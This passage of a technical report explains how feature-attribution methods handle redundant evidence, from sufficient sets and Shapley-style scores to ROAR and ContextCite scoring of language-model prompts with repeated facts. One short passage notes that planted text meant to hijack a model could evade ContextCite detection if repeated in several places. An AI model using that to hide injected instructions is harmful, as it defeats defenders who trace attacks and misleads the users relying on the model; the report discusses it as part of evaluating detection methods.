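The correction also doesn't settle how much more credit the link deserves than the demand. The link's score equals the demand's under the share of sets, is twice as high under Deegan–Packel, and is four times as high under the corrected Shapley value. All three methods start from the same two sets, so the ratios differ only because the methods weight those sets differently. An analyst who can show readers the sets doesn't have to defend any one ratio.

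### What a complete list costs

One input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) point out in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. Finding the contrastive sets first doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing a feature's share is #P-hard even when every contrastive set is known and each contains only two features. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, and computer scientists generally consider the hardest of them more difficult than NP-hard problems.

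The proof treats each feature as a point and each contrastive pair as a line joining two points. A minimal sufficient set is a minimal group of points that touches every line. Counting these groups is known to be #P-complete, and the proof shows that anyone who could compute the shares quickly could also count the groups quickly.

The researchers computed exact shares for 75 inputs to boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels to make this possible. A search aimed at sufficient sets averaged 54 minutes per input and ranged from 2 seconds to about 8 hours. A search aimed at contrastive sets, which also finds the sufficient sets as it runs, averaged more than 5 hours. The computation can be much faster for simpler models. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey computed exact shares in under a second per input for logistic regression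 models that predict software defects.

An analyst can stop the search early and compute shares from the sets found so far. On the small images, the average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings and the exact rankings was 0.49 to 0.58 after ten seconds, depending on the dataset, and 0.80 to 0.92 after 20 minutes. For SHAP's rankings, it was 0.24 to 0.48. Yu and colleagues say it is an open question whether the estimates converge this quickly in general.

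A partial list gives the best estimates when its sets differ from one another. The search for contrastive sets found fewer sufficient sets, but they were more varied, so its early estimates were closer to the exact shares. The search for sufficient sets caught up and finished sooner. Yu, Farr and colleagues therefore start with the first search and switch to the second, which took an average of 58 minutes to finish.

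If the search stops before finding every set, a score above zero is still reliable evidence that a feature contributed, but a score of 0 or 1 may change if a longer search finds another set. For example, if the search on the phishing message finds {B, C} and stops, the demand and the password request each have a share of 1 and the link has a share of 0. The demand and the password request contribute, because they belong to a verified minimal sufficient set, but neither is necessary, and the link also contributes.

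### When few sets guarantee the output

All these scores assume that we can tell whether a set is sufficient. The strict definition covers even combinations of values that never occur in practice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the sets longer than necessary and harder to interpret. If a model's output nearly always depends a little on every feature, the only strictly sufficient set may be the whole input. Every feature then has a share of 1, so the scores are of little use to the analyst.

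If the output is a number, Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, δ. The model gave the earlier review with "nice" and "very good" a score of 0.9. With δ = 0, the only minimal sufficient set is {"very", "good"}. With δ = 0.25, {"nice"} is also sufficient, because the score can't fall below 0.7 while that word remains. The share for "nice" then rises from 0 to 1/2, and the shares for "very" and "good" fall from 1 to 1/2.

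Another option is to require only that the set preserve the output with high probability, as in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022). This can give much shorter sets, but the scores then depend on the probability threshold. With the sixteen equally likely messages used earlier for LENS, a threshold of 0.75 gave {A}, {B} and {C}. The link, the demand and the password request then each have a share of 1/3 under both formal feature attribution and Deegan–Packel, and a responsibility index of 1, so the scores no longer show that the demand needs the password request.

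Lowering the threshold also removes the guarantee that a sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features. In the message without a link, keeping only the demand preserves the flag with probability 0.75. Also fixing the absence of a link lowers that probability to 0.5, because the flag then depends on the password request. A search that relies on the guarantee can therefore miss sufficient sets, as it can for the beer-review program.

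The chart of scores can be long even when the sufficient sets are short. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that, in practice, many more features have a share above zero than appear in a single sufficient set. An analyst who shortens the chart by hiding low scores may hide a whole route, since a feature that is sufficient alone has a share of only 1/10 when there are nine other sets.

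## Checking an attribution

The methods in the last section gave the link different amounts of credit, even though they started from the same two sufficient sets. To decide whether to trust an attribution, an analyst usually runs the model with the highest-ranked features kept or removed and looks at the output. Each such check is suited to one of the questions from the start of this report. An attribution can therefore fail a check because it is wrong or because it answers a different question, and the result doesn't show which.

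### Keeping the top features or removing them

The *keep-only test* keeps only a chosen set S of features and measures how far the output falls, v(N) − v(S). A small fall supports the explanation. The *removal test* removes S and keeps the rest, and a large fall, v(N) − v(N without S), supports the explanation. Sridhar and colleagues call the first measure sufficiency and the second sensitivity. Researchers who work on text usually call the second comprehensiveness.

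| Set | Fall when we keep only this set | Fall when we remove it | Kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0 | minimal sufficient set |
| {B, C} | 0 | 0 | minimal sufficient set |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | contrastive set |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 1 | all contributing features |
| {B} | 1 | 0 | half of a route |
| {D} | 1 | 0 | null feature |

The set {A} correctly identifies the link as enough for the flag. It passes the keep-only test but fails the removal test, because the demand and the password request still trigger the flag. {A, B} passes both tests, but it isn't a minimal sufficient set, since the link was enough without the demand. The demand alone gets the same results as the greeting, so even both tests together can't distinguish a contributing feature from one that has no effect on the filter's output.

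If adding features never cancels the output, a set passes the keep-only test if it contains a whole route, and the removal test if it contains at least one member of every route. Methods that look for one small sufficient set, such as the deletion algorithm, therefore tend to do better on the keep-only test, while methods that look for contrastive sets or spread credit over all the routes tend to do better on the removal test. For example, if ten interchangeable features are each enough to produce the output, any one of them passes the keep-only test, but a set must contain all ten to pass the removal test.

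Most attribution methods rank features instead of selecting a set, so researchers often repeat the tests with the top feature, the top two, and so on. A *deletion curve* shows the output as we remove features, starting with the highest-ranked. An *insertion curve* shows the output as we add features to an empty input in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. The table gives the filter's output after removing or adding one, two and three features.

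| Ranking | Deletion curve | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A, D, B, C | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B, C, A, D | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

A ranking that puts the greeting second gets a perfect result on the insertion curve, because adding features after the link has triggered the flag doesn't change the output. The deletion curve is the same whether the link or the demand comes first. The last ranking lists one complete route and then the other, which might be the clearest order for a reader, but it gets the worse result on both curves. Leave-one-out scores all four features zero, so its curves depend entirely on how the software breaks ties.

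*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of time-series models rely too heavily on the keep-only test. In its example, a model detects heart attacks from electrocardiograms. The decisive evidence is a raised segment of the trace, often accompanied by a lowered segment in the opposite leads. Keeping either segment alone preserves the prediction, but of the two, only the raised segment changes the prediction when masked. The lowered segment is still there when the raised one is masked but no longer preserves the prediction, so the rest of the trace must count against the diagnosis.

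The TimePNS paper recommends explaining a prediction with a set of features that has a high probability of both preserving the prediction when kept and changing it when removed. If removing features means deleting them, this probability is 0 for {A} and 1 for {A, B}. TimePNS estimates necessity by changing one hidden factor behind the signals at a time. If two independent factors were each enough for the prediction, both would appear unnecessary, and a method that suppresses unnecessary factors could suppress both.

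### Two image patches that are each enough

To check whether a method credits every route, we need an input whose routes we know. Khakzar and colleagues made such inputs for an image classifier. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in two patches, keeping the network's weights fixed. They pushed the output for a chosen class towards a fixed value and penalized any change in that output when they removed one patch and kept the other. Either patch alone then gave the same output as both together, as in "A or B".

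For each attribution method, they added up the credit inside each patch and correlated the two totals across images. A method that credits only one of the patches should show a low or negative correlation. In a separate experiment with 1,000 images, they paired a patch that produced the class with a null patch, built to produce a different class without affecting the first. They measured the null patch's share of the total credit.

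| Method | Correlation between two sufficient patches | Relative credit to a null patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| GradCAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| GuidedBackprop | 0.703 | 0.704 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it tends to choose one patch. IBA also looks for a small region and leans toward one patch. Naming one patch correctly answers what was enough for the prediction, although the paper treats equal credit as the desirable result.

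GuidedBackprop, a modified gradient method, seems to share credit best, but it also gives a lot of credit to the null patch. When an image contained patches for two classes, it highlighted both, whichever class it was explaining. Khakzar and colleagues therefore warn that a method may credit both sufficient patches simply because it credits everything in the image. GradCAM, which uses activations from a network's deep layers, gives the null patch little credit, so it is a better candidate for crediting both patches because they are sufficient, although its correlation is still weak.

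The correlation is also a poor measure of equal credit. If a method splits the credit 0.51 to 0.49 on one image and 0.49 to 0.51 on another, the two patches get almost equal credit, but the correlation is −1. Splits of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.8 have a correlation of 1, although one patch always gets twice as much as the other. This matters most for integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a total that the experiment held nearly constant, so its correlation of 0.212 doesn't show that it divided the credit unevenly. The smaller patch's share of the two patches' credit would be a more direct measure.

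The null-patch result needs a similar qualification, because some of the credit integrated gradients gave the patch may reflect real effects of fainter versions of it. The optimization made the patch irrelevant when it was fully present or fully absent, but integrated gradients also uses the network's output for the versions in between.

Most of these methods and networks are now of historical interest. The design is still useful because anyone with access to a current model's gradients can build the same kind of input for it. However, Khakzar and colleagues found it hard to balance the competing objectives even with two patches.

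### Retraining without the top features

A model may respond strangely to masked inputs because it never saw any in training, as with the blacked-out brain scans. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid this problem. The researcher removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random features, the result supports the ranking.

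Retraining tests what the data contain rather than what the original model used. In the earlier example with two identical columns, the model reads only x1, so the correct attribution gives all the credit to x1. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model learns the same rule from x2 and is just as accurate, so the test doesn't support the correct attribution. The 2018 paper acknowledges that when variables are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

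Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the problem with a review that calls a movie "great" and says the writer "liked" it. If "great" is masked, a retrained model can still learn the sentiment from "liked". They therefore treat a ROAR result as inconclusive when masking the words ranked most important hurts the retrained model's performance no more than masking random words.

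*Recursive ROAR* is a variant that recalculates the attributions after each round of retraining and masks the new top-ranked words as well. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it too. One test used synthetic data with 16 features, four of which were informative and redundant with one another. With a linear model's weights as the attribution, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible removal order and ordinary ROAR did worse. On medical records for predicting diabetes, which contain many redundancies, only the recursive version showed that gradient scores were faithful.

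Recursive ROAR still can't show which copy the original model used. Suppose the model uses only x1, but a faulty method credits its copy, x2. We remove x2 and retrain, and the new model uses x1. The method can now credit only x1, so we remove that too and accuracy collapses. A correct method would lead us to remove the same two columns in the opposite order, with the same accuracy after each round.

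Another limit is that each round trains a new model, so the test evaluates a method on a model architecture and a task, not on the particular model an analyst wants to explain. Madsen and colleagues compared four methods on eight datasets and found that the results depended heavily on the architecture and the task. They scored each method by how much faster accuracy fell than under random masking, so 0% means no better than random. On a dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with an older recurrent network and 56.7% with the transformer RoBERTa.

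Masking can also reveal the label. If the test masks "bad" in negative reviews because the word supports the negative label, any remaining "bad" indicates a positive review. A retrained model can learn this pattern, which makes a good attribution look worse.

In images, the smoothness of an attribution map can affect its ROAR result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GuidedBackprop, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. Four other methods did better, and the researchers suspected that the smoothness of some attribution maps helped. When they smoothed the map from their own method, it matched the best result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. Redundancy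 is a plausible cause, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and removing scattered pixels leaves their neighbours in place.

### Planting copies in the data

In recent benchmarks, researchers add redundant features themselves, so they know which features are copies. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) added exact copies of features to malware data and measured how much SHAP credit the originals lost. An original that shares its credit equally with one copy should lose half of it. With LightGBM, a library for building boosted tree models, the loss settled at 40% to 50% and the predictions didn't change. The loss stayed in that range as the number of copies rose to 100 per group, because the trees made little or no use of the extra copies. With XGBoost, a similar library, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their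 credit, while others briefly gained some.

The paper counts this transfer of credit as a failure of SHAP. But a tree model given identical columns may use the copy, in which case the copy deserves credit. The experiment shows more clearly that a feature's SHAP score can halve without any change in the predictions or in the evidence behind them.

Sengupta and colleagues test a method by adding a near-copy of a feature to the data. They delete the copy's score from the resulting explanation and compare the remaining scores with an explanation of the data without the copy. Reliability is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average difference between the two explanations. If a method splits a credit of 1 equally between a feature and its copy, deleting the copy's score leaves the feature with 1/2, where the original explanation had 1. The difference is 1/2, so the reliability is 2/3. Adding the two halves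 together would have given a reliability of 1, so the result depends on whether the benchmark deletes the copy's score or adds it to the feature's.

A method that gave zero to every feature of every input would also score a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues say their index is meant to complement tests of correctness, not replace them. In their later work on MCIR, they conclude that scores with and without conditioning on the original column measure different things. Knowing which features are copies therefore doesn't determine the right scores.

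Another kind of benchmark tests whether scores reveal redundancy at all. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) labels features by how they act in a prediction and tries to recover the labels from SHAP scores. Its labels "redundant" and "gated" correspond roughly to the features in "A or B" and "A and B". A feature's own SHAP score distinguished the two with an accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for always guessing the more common label. Adding its main effect and interactions raised the accuracy to only 0.66, but adding the total SHAP score of all the other features raised it to 0.96. The labels come from the paper's own taxonomy, so these results show how well SHAP can reproduce that taxonomy. They are still a good reason to distrust conclusions about redundancy drawn from a single feature's SHAP score.

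### How often top-ranked features are necessary or sufficient

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. The study used 200 test cases from each of three income and credit datasets, and two programs that search for *counterfactuals*, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. To test necessity, each program could change only the feature in question, and the score was the share of attempts that produced a new counterfactual. To test sufficiency, each program could change every feature except that one, and the score was how much the success rate fell compared with when it could change any feature.

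On German Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the datasets. On the third, from LendingClub, sufficiency stayed below 20% with one of the search programs, even for loan grade, the dominant feature. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, so the rankings carried some information.

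LIME and SHAP could have identified the right features despite these low figures. If any 10 of 20 warning signs are enough for a flag and all 20 are present, each sign contributes even though none is necessary or sufficient on its own. Many credit decisions may work this way, with several moderate factors adding up to more than enough for the outcome.

The method of counting also lowers the necessity scores. The researchers asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, but the LendingClub grade has only seven levels, so changing the grade alone can give at most six, or 75% of eight, however much the model depends on it. They also compared each top feature with all the features outside the top three. On German Credit, that group scored almost 100%, which isn't surprising because it has 17 features to change at once.

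Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, object that the earlier study examined only the top three features and only the standard versions of each method. They rank every feature and vary the collection of nearby samples. They also define sufficiency and necessity differently. To measure sufficiency, they give the feature's value to nearby samples with a different prediction and count how many switch to the original prediction. For necessity, they take samples that share the feature's value and the prediction, change that value, and count how many predictions change. The table applies both sets of definitions to the phishing message, with one counterfactual per search and all sixteen combinations as the nearby samples.

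| Feature | Necessity, Kommiya Mothilal | Sufficiency, Kommiya Mothilal | Necessity, Pawar | Sufficiency, Pawar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Demand | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Password request | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the definitions by Pawar and colleagues distinguish the demand from the greeting, because their samples include messages without a link. The 3/4 here, like the link's earlier necessity of 0.8, describes a collection of messages rather than this message alone. A report that an attribution method "finds necessary features" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the definition of necessity and the samples used.

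### What the scores can't guarantee

Some of these failures are unavoidable for a large class of methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, considers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.

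Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds when one feature changes slightly, such as "it rises" and "it falls", using only the attribution. Call the user's chance of recognizing the first description *specificity* and the chance of recognizing the second *sensitivity*, each in the worst case over all models that fit the description. The theorem states that

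specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

An example with one feature shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness forces the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model's output is 1 everywhere, while another's is 1 at the baseline, falls to 0.5 halfway, rises back to 1 at the input and keeps rising beyond it. The feature gets a score of 0 in both models, although small changes to the input affect only the second model's output. For models with more features, the proof uses linearity to build such pairs for whichever feature the user asks about.

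The theorem applies only to model classes flexible enough to contain these pairs, such as neural networks, and to features that can take many values. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores show how the output responds. It also doesn't apply to the phishing filter, because the filter's features are only present or absent. The filter's Shapley values correctly identify the contributing features. Methods without completeness, such as plain gradients, leave-one-out or the share of sufficient sets, are also outside the theorem, though they can fail for other reasons.

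Even so, the filters "A and B" and "A or B" show the same limit on a small scale, because their Shapley values are identical. Suppose someone who sees these scores concludes with probability p that deleting one feature is enough to stop the flag. They are right with probability p about the first filter and 1 − p about the second, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how the methods perform on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The tests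 varied features by up to 10% of their range, which suits methods that measure the model's behavior near the input. They don't show how well SHAP identifies features that would matter if they were removed entirely.

One recommended way to check an attribution is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. If the output can't change too abruptly, a real effect extends over a range of values, so enough random samples will find it. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs would, by one calculation, detect a small effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for questions about a few features.

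When several routes exist, whoever asks the question also has to specify what happens to the other features. If we varied each feature of the phishing message while keeping the rest fixed, we would again find no effect for any of them. A sender who wants to know whether deleting both the link and the demand is enough to change the filter's output can run the filter once on the message without them.

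## Attributing a language model's answer when its prompt repeats the evidence

People who use a language model to answer questions about documents rarely know which parts of the prompt to remove together. Suppose an analyst gives a model a company's annual report and asks for the year's net income. The figure might appear in the income statement, in a table of key figures and in the letter to shareholders. Any one of these is enough for a correct answer, so the answer stays the same if the analyst removes only one.

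The features here are parts of the prompt, such as sentences, pages or retrieved documents, which researchers call *sources*. They usually remove a source by deleting its text. They keep the original answer fixed and define v(S) as the probability that the model would produce it from a prompt with only the question and the sources in S. They can compute this without generating a new answer each time, because running a language model on a text gives a probability for each successive word.

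### Leave-one-out scores for a prompt

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source on a logarithmic scale:

score of source i = log p(answer | question, all sources) − log p(answer | question, all sources except i)

Suppose the model gives the correct net income a probability of 0.99 when the prompt contains at least one copy of the figure and 0.01 when it contains none. A single copy scores ln 0.99 − ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If there are two or more copies, each scores 0, the same as a page about the company's offices.

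Even one run per source takes a lot of computation when the model is large and the document is long. AttriBoT combines shortcuts that together can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. It reuses intermediate results for the text before the deleted source, which avoids about half of the computation. It can also score whole paragraphs, discard the low-scoring ones, and score only the sentences in the rest. A smaller model from the same family can also replace the large one. On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

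The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score roughly equals the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. But if two sentences in a paragraph state the net income and no other paragraph does, each sentence scores 0, although removing the whole paragraph lowers the log-probability by 4.6. Such a gap suggests redundancy within the paragraph.

If the copies are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores 0 and the shortcut may discard them all. If it keeps exactly one, that copy scores 4.6 in the shortened prompt, so the shortcut finds a source that the exact calculation would miss. Liu and colleagues judged their shortcuts mainly by how well they recovered the sources with unusually high exact scores. Copies don't have high exact scores, so those results don't show how the shortcuts perform on copies.

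### ContextCite

Random removals can find copies that leave-one-out misses, because some of them delete every copy. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt the linear surrogate to language models in four steps:

1. Make a number of shortened prompts, keeping each source with probability 1/2. The experiments used between 32 and 256.
2. For each shortened prompt, calculate the probability p of the original answer.
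3. Convert p to its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)). A linear model can predict any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logit has no such limits.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit as a constant plus a weight for each source kept. The fit uses the Lasso, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The weights are the scores.

The penalty makes it possible to score many sources with few runs. In one example, 32 shortened prompts were enough to score the 98 sentences of a text about Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects.

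Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that few sources are usually relevant to a statement. But they counted a source as relevant only if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. This excludes interchangeable copies, so it underestimates how many sources support a statement when the text repeats evidence.

In the net income example, the logit is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, with at least one copy present and about −4.6 with none, a difference of 9.2. Without the penalty, the weights approach Banzhaf values as the number of samples grows, so each of k copies gets a weight of 9.2/2ᵏ⁻¹.

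| Copies of the figure | Leave-one-out score of each | ContextCite weight of each, without the penalty | Chance that all 32 shortened prompts keep a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.04 | 94% |

The penalty can set the smaller weights to zero. In its usual form, the Lasso minimizes half the average squared error plus α times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With many samples, this moves each weight towards zero by about 4α. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set α to 0.01. With five copies, this would reduce each copy's weight only from 0.57 to 0.53, but with nine copies it would set every copy's weight to zero. If α were 0.15, the weights would also be zero with five copies, but with two copies they would still be about 4.0 each.

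At the paper's setting, the greater risk is having too few samples, as with the 20 interchangeable features earlier. With five copies of the evidence and 32 shortened prompts, there is a 36% chance that no prompt omits all five copies, in which case every source scores zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, because the response would then change only if all of them were missing. They suggest setting aside a few shortened prompts and checking whether the scores predict the results. This check has the same weakness as the fit. With five copies and ten prompts set aside, there is a 73% chance that each of the ten keeps at least one copy, in which case there would be no change to predict. Deleting the suspected copies together is a more direct test.

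Repetition also matters when an attacker has planted text in a document to hijack the model. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of such attacks. If an attacker repeated that text in several places, each copy could score much lower.

Earlier sentences in an answer can provide another route to a later one. To score a single sentence with ContextCite, analysts can give the model the preceding sentences as well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so deleting the birth date from the document may not affect the second sentence's probability. Scoring both sentences together avoids this problem, because the model then has to get the birth date from the document.

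### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured repetition in two benchmarks that test models on long documents with text, tables and charts. Each benchmark lists the official evidence for every answer. The researchers looked for *strict copies*, which are other places that state the same value for the same thing and are enough on their own to establish the fact. For example, one question asks for the highest share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The official evidence is a chart on page 7 that gives 92%. The same number also appears in the text of page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

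In the test sample from the first benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of 154 questions had a strict copy outside the official evidence (95% confidence interval 14% to 26%). In the second, MMDocRAG, the model receives 15 retrieved passages and images for each question. For 28% of 196 questions, a retrieved passage or image outside the official evidence supplied a required fact by itself. Retrieval makes copies more likely because a search for relevant passages tends to return several that contain the same information.

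The rate depends heavily on the kind of document. In the larger MMLongBench-Doc sample, which also included questions used to develop the method, 54% of questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. Many copies were in a different form from the original, most often a sentence restating a value from a chart. A search for matching text can miss these copies.

Claude, a language model, made all the labels, and two people independently reviewed 60 of the questions. They confirmed all 15 of the positive labels they checked in MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 in MMDocRAG. In each benchmark, both reviewers also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled as having none. Correcting for this raises the estimates to between 30% and 36%, but the correction depends on very few questions. The development sample gave a much higher rate of 43%, which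 chance alone doesn't easily explain. A fifth of questions is therefore a cautious estimate for this kind of document, and the true share could be a third.

### Masking one copy or all of them

Yuan and colleagues then tested what happens when an analyst masks only the official evidence. They gave each model six pages, including the official evidence and, where one existed, a page with a copy. They masked lines of text by covering them with grey boxes. They ran each question with no mask, with the official evidence masked, and with every known copy masked as well. Three models read images of the pages, while Qwen3-4B read the text. The table includes only questions that had a copy of the evidence and that the model answered correctly with no mask.

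| Model | Questions | Still correct with official evidence masked | Still correct with every known copy masked | Correct in the first case but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, masking one region would suggest that the region made no difference, although masking every known copy changed the answer. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of correct answers, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result.

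Each model's percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, so the confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the interval around 41% runs from 23% to 59%. The researchers also selected the questions and made sure that a copy was present, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. An ordinary search often produces the same situation, though. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, the top five pages from a standard keyword search included both the official evidence and a copy.

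Two models also failed a validity check. On questions thought to have no copies, masking the official evidence should usually make the model fail. The researchers had decided in advance that no more than 20% of correct answers should survive, excluding questions the model could answer without a document. The rates were 20.4% for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In most of the surviving cases, the fact was still somewhere in the input, for example in a picture. Such answers survive both masks, so missed copies probably make the figures of 41% to 56% too low. But that explanation came only after the check had failed, so the results are firmer for the other two models.

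### Whether the model needed a passage, a fact or a particular copy

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that masking experiments often confuse:

- Did the answer need this region? Masking the region alone answers this.
- Did the answer depend on the fact? Masking every place that states the fact answers this.
- Which copy did the model read? Neither experiment answers this.

For the net income, the answers might be that no single passage was necessary, that the model did depend on the figure being in the report, and that nobody can tell which page supplied it. Masking can't settle the third question because it is about preemption, as in the example of the program that stops after its first successful check.

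Confusing the first two questions can lead a system to reject good answers. A method called EVICT masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the official evidence, this test would reject 86% of its correct answers when the prompt contains copies of that evidence and 16% when it doesn't. The model's citations were too inaccurate for the researchers to test this directly.

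The same confusion can distort benchmarks. DocAttriBench builds its official evidence by masking parts of a page and keeping the part whose removal most affects the answer, after filtering out ambiguous cases. Of the questions Yuan and colleagues had labelled, it retained 68% of those without repeated evidence but only 37% of those with it. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the filter removed questions with repeated evidence. An attribution method could then score well partly because the benchmark has fewer of the hardest cases.

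Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies sources that support it. A model that cites page 34 for the 92% has given a valid corroborative citation, even if it took the figure from page 7. Many benchmarks would mark the citation wrong because page 34 isn't the official evidence. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for citing copies, 11% of pairs among 65 competitive systems switched order. One system moved from 20th place to 4th, largely because the original scoring had penalized it for citing one sufficient passage instead of all of them.

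### ContextCite on documents with copies

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with Qwen3-4B on the text of the same pages, using 128 shortened prompts for each of 69 correct answers. When the fact appeared only once, the block of text with the official evidence had an average rank of 2.7. When there was a copy, its average rank fell to 13.0 and it received about a third of the score. All the copies together received about as much as the single block did in documents where the fact appeared once.

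This is close to what the calculation above predicts. Without a penalty, each of two copies would get half the weight of a single source, and each of three would get a quarter. The total suggests that ContextCite still detected the fact but spread the credit over several places, so an analyst who reads only the top few blocks could miss all of those places.

The individual rankings were also unstable. Block scores computed from 64 shortened prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with those computed from 128. The researchers therefore reported averages and drew no conclusions about single documents. An analyst who needs to explain one answer can't use averages, and should repeat the fit with new random samples before relying on the ranking.

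### Finding the copies automatically

To mask every copy, an analyst first has to find them. Yuan and colleagues propose a procedure they call *set-level masking*:

1. Show a model the region being tested, along with the question and answer. The model writes down the fact that the region provides and lists the numbers or phrases that express it.
2. Search the document for blocks of text that contain these numbers or phrases, or that a keyword search ranks as relevant to the fact.
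3. Show the model each block and ask whether it establishes the same fact by itself.
4. Mask the original region and every block the model accepts, then ask the original question again.

Qwen2.5-VL kept 86.2% of its correct answers when only the official evidence was masked, 37.9% with automatic set-level masking, and 24.1% when whole blocks around every labelled copy were masked. The automatic method therefore closed (86.2 − 37.9)/(86.2 − 24.1), or 78%, of the gap. The figures for InternVL3 and Qwen3-4B were almost the same. The confidence intervals start at about 50%, so these results support the method but don't show precisely how well it works.

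The detector is less reliable on whole documents. It found only 47% of the pages with labelled copies, well below the researchers' target of 70%. Half of the pages it accepted had no labelled copy, though a reviewer later found copies on some of them that the original labels had missed. The masking experiment was easier because the procedure only had to search six pages for copies. The procedure found at least one copy for 21 of the 29 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly.

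A simpler method masks every block that contains one of the key numbers or phrases, without checking it. This removed the answers at least as effectively, but it masked three times the area. Only 27% of the additional blocks contained a copy, compared with 61% for the method with the check, because a number such as "41%" often occurs in a report with unrelated meanings. If the answer changes after this masking, the analyst can't be sure that losing the fact caused the change.

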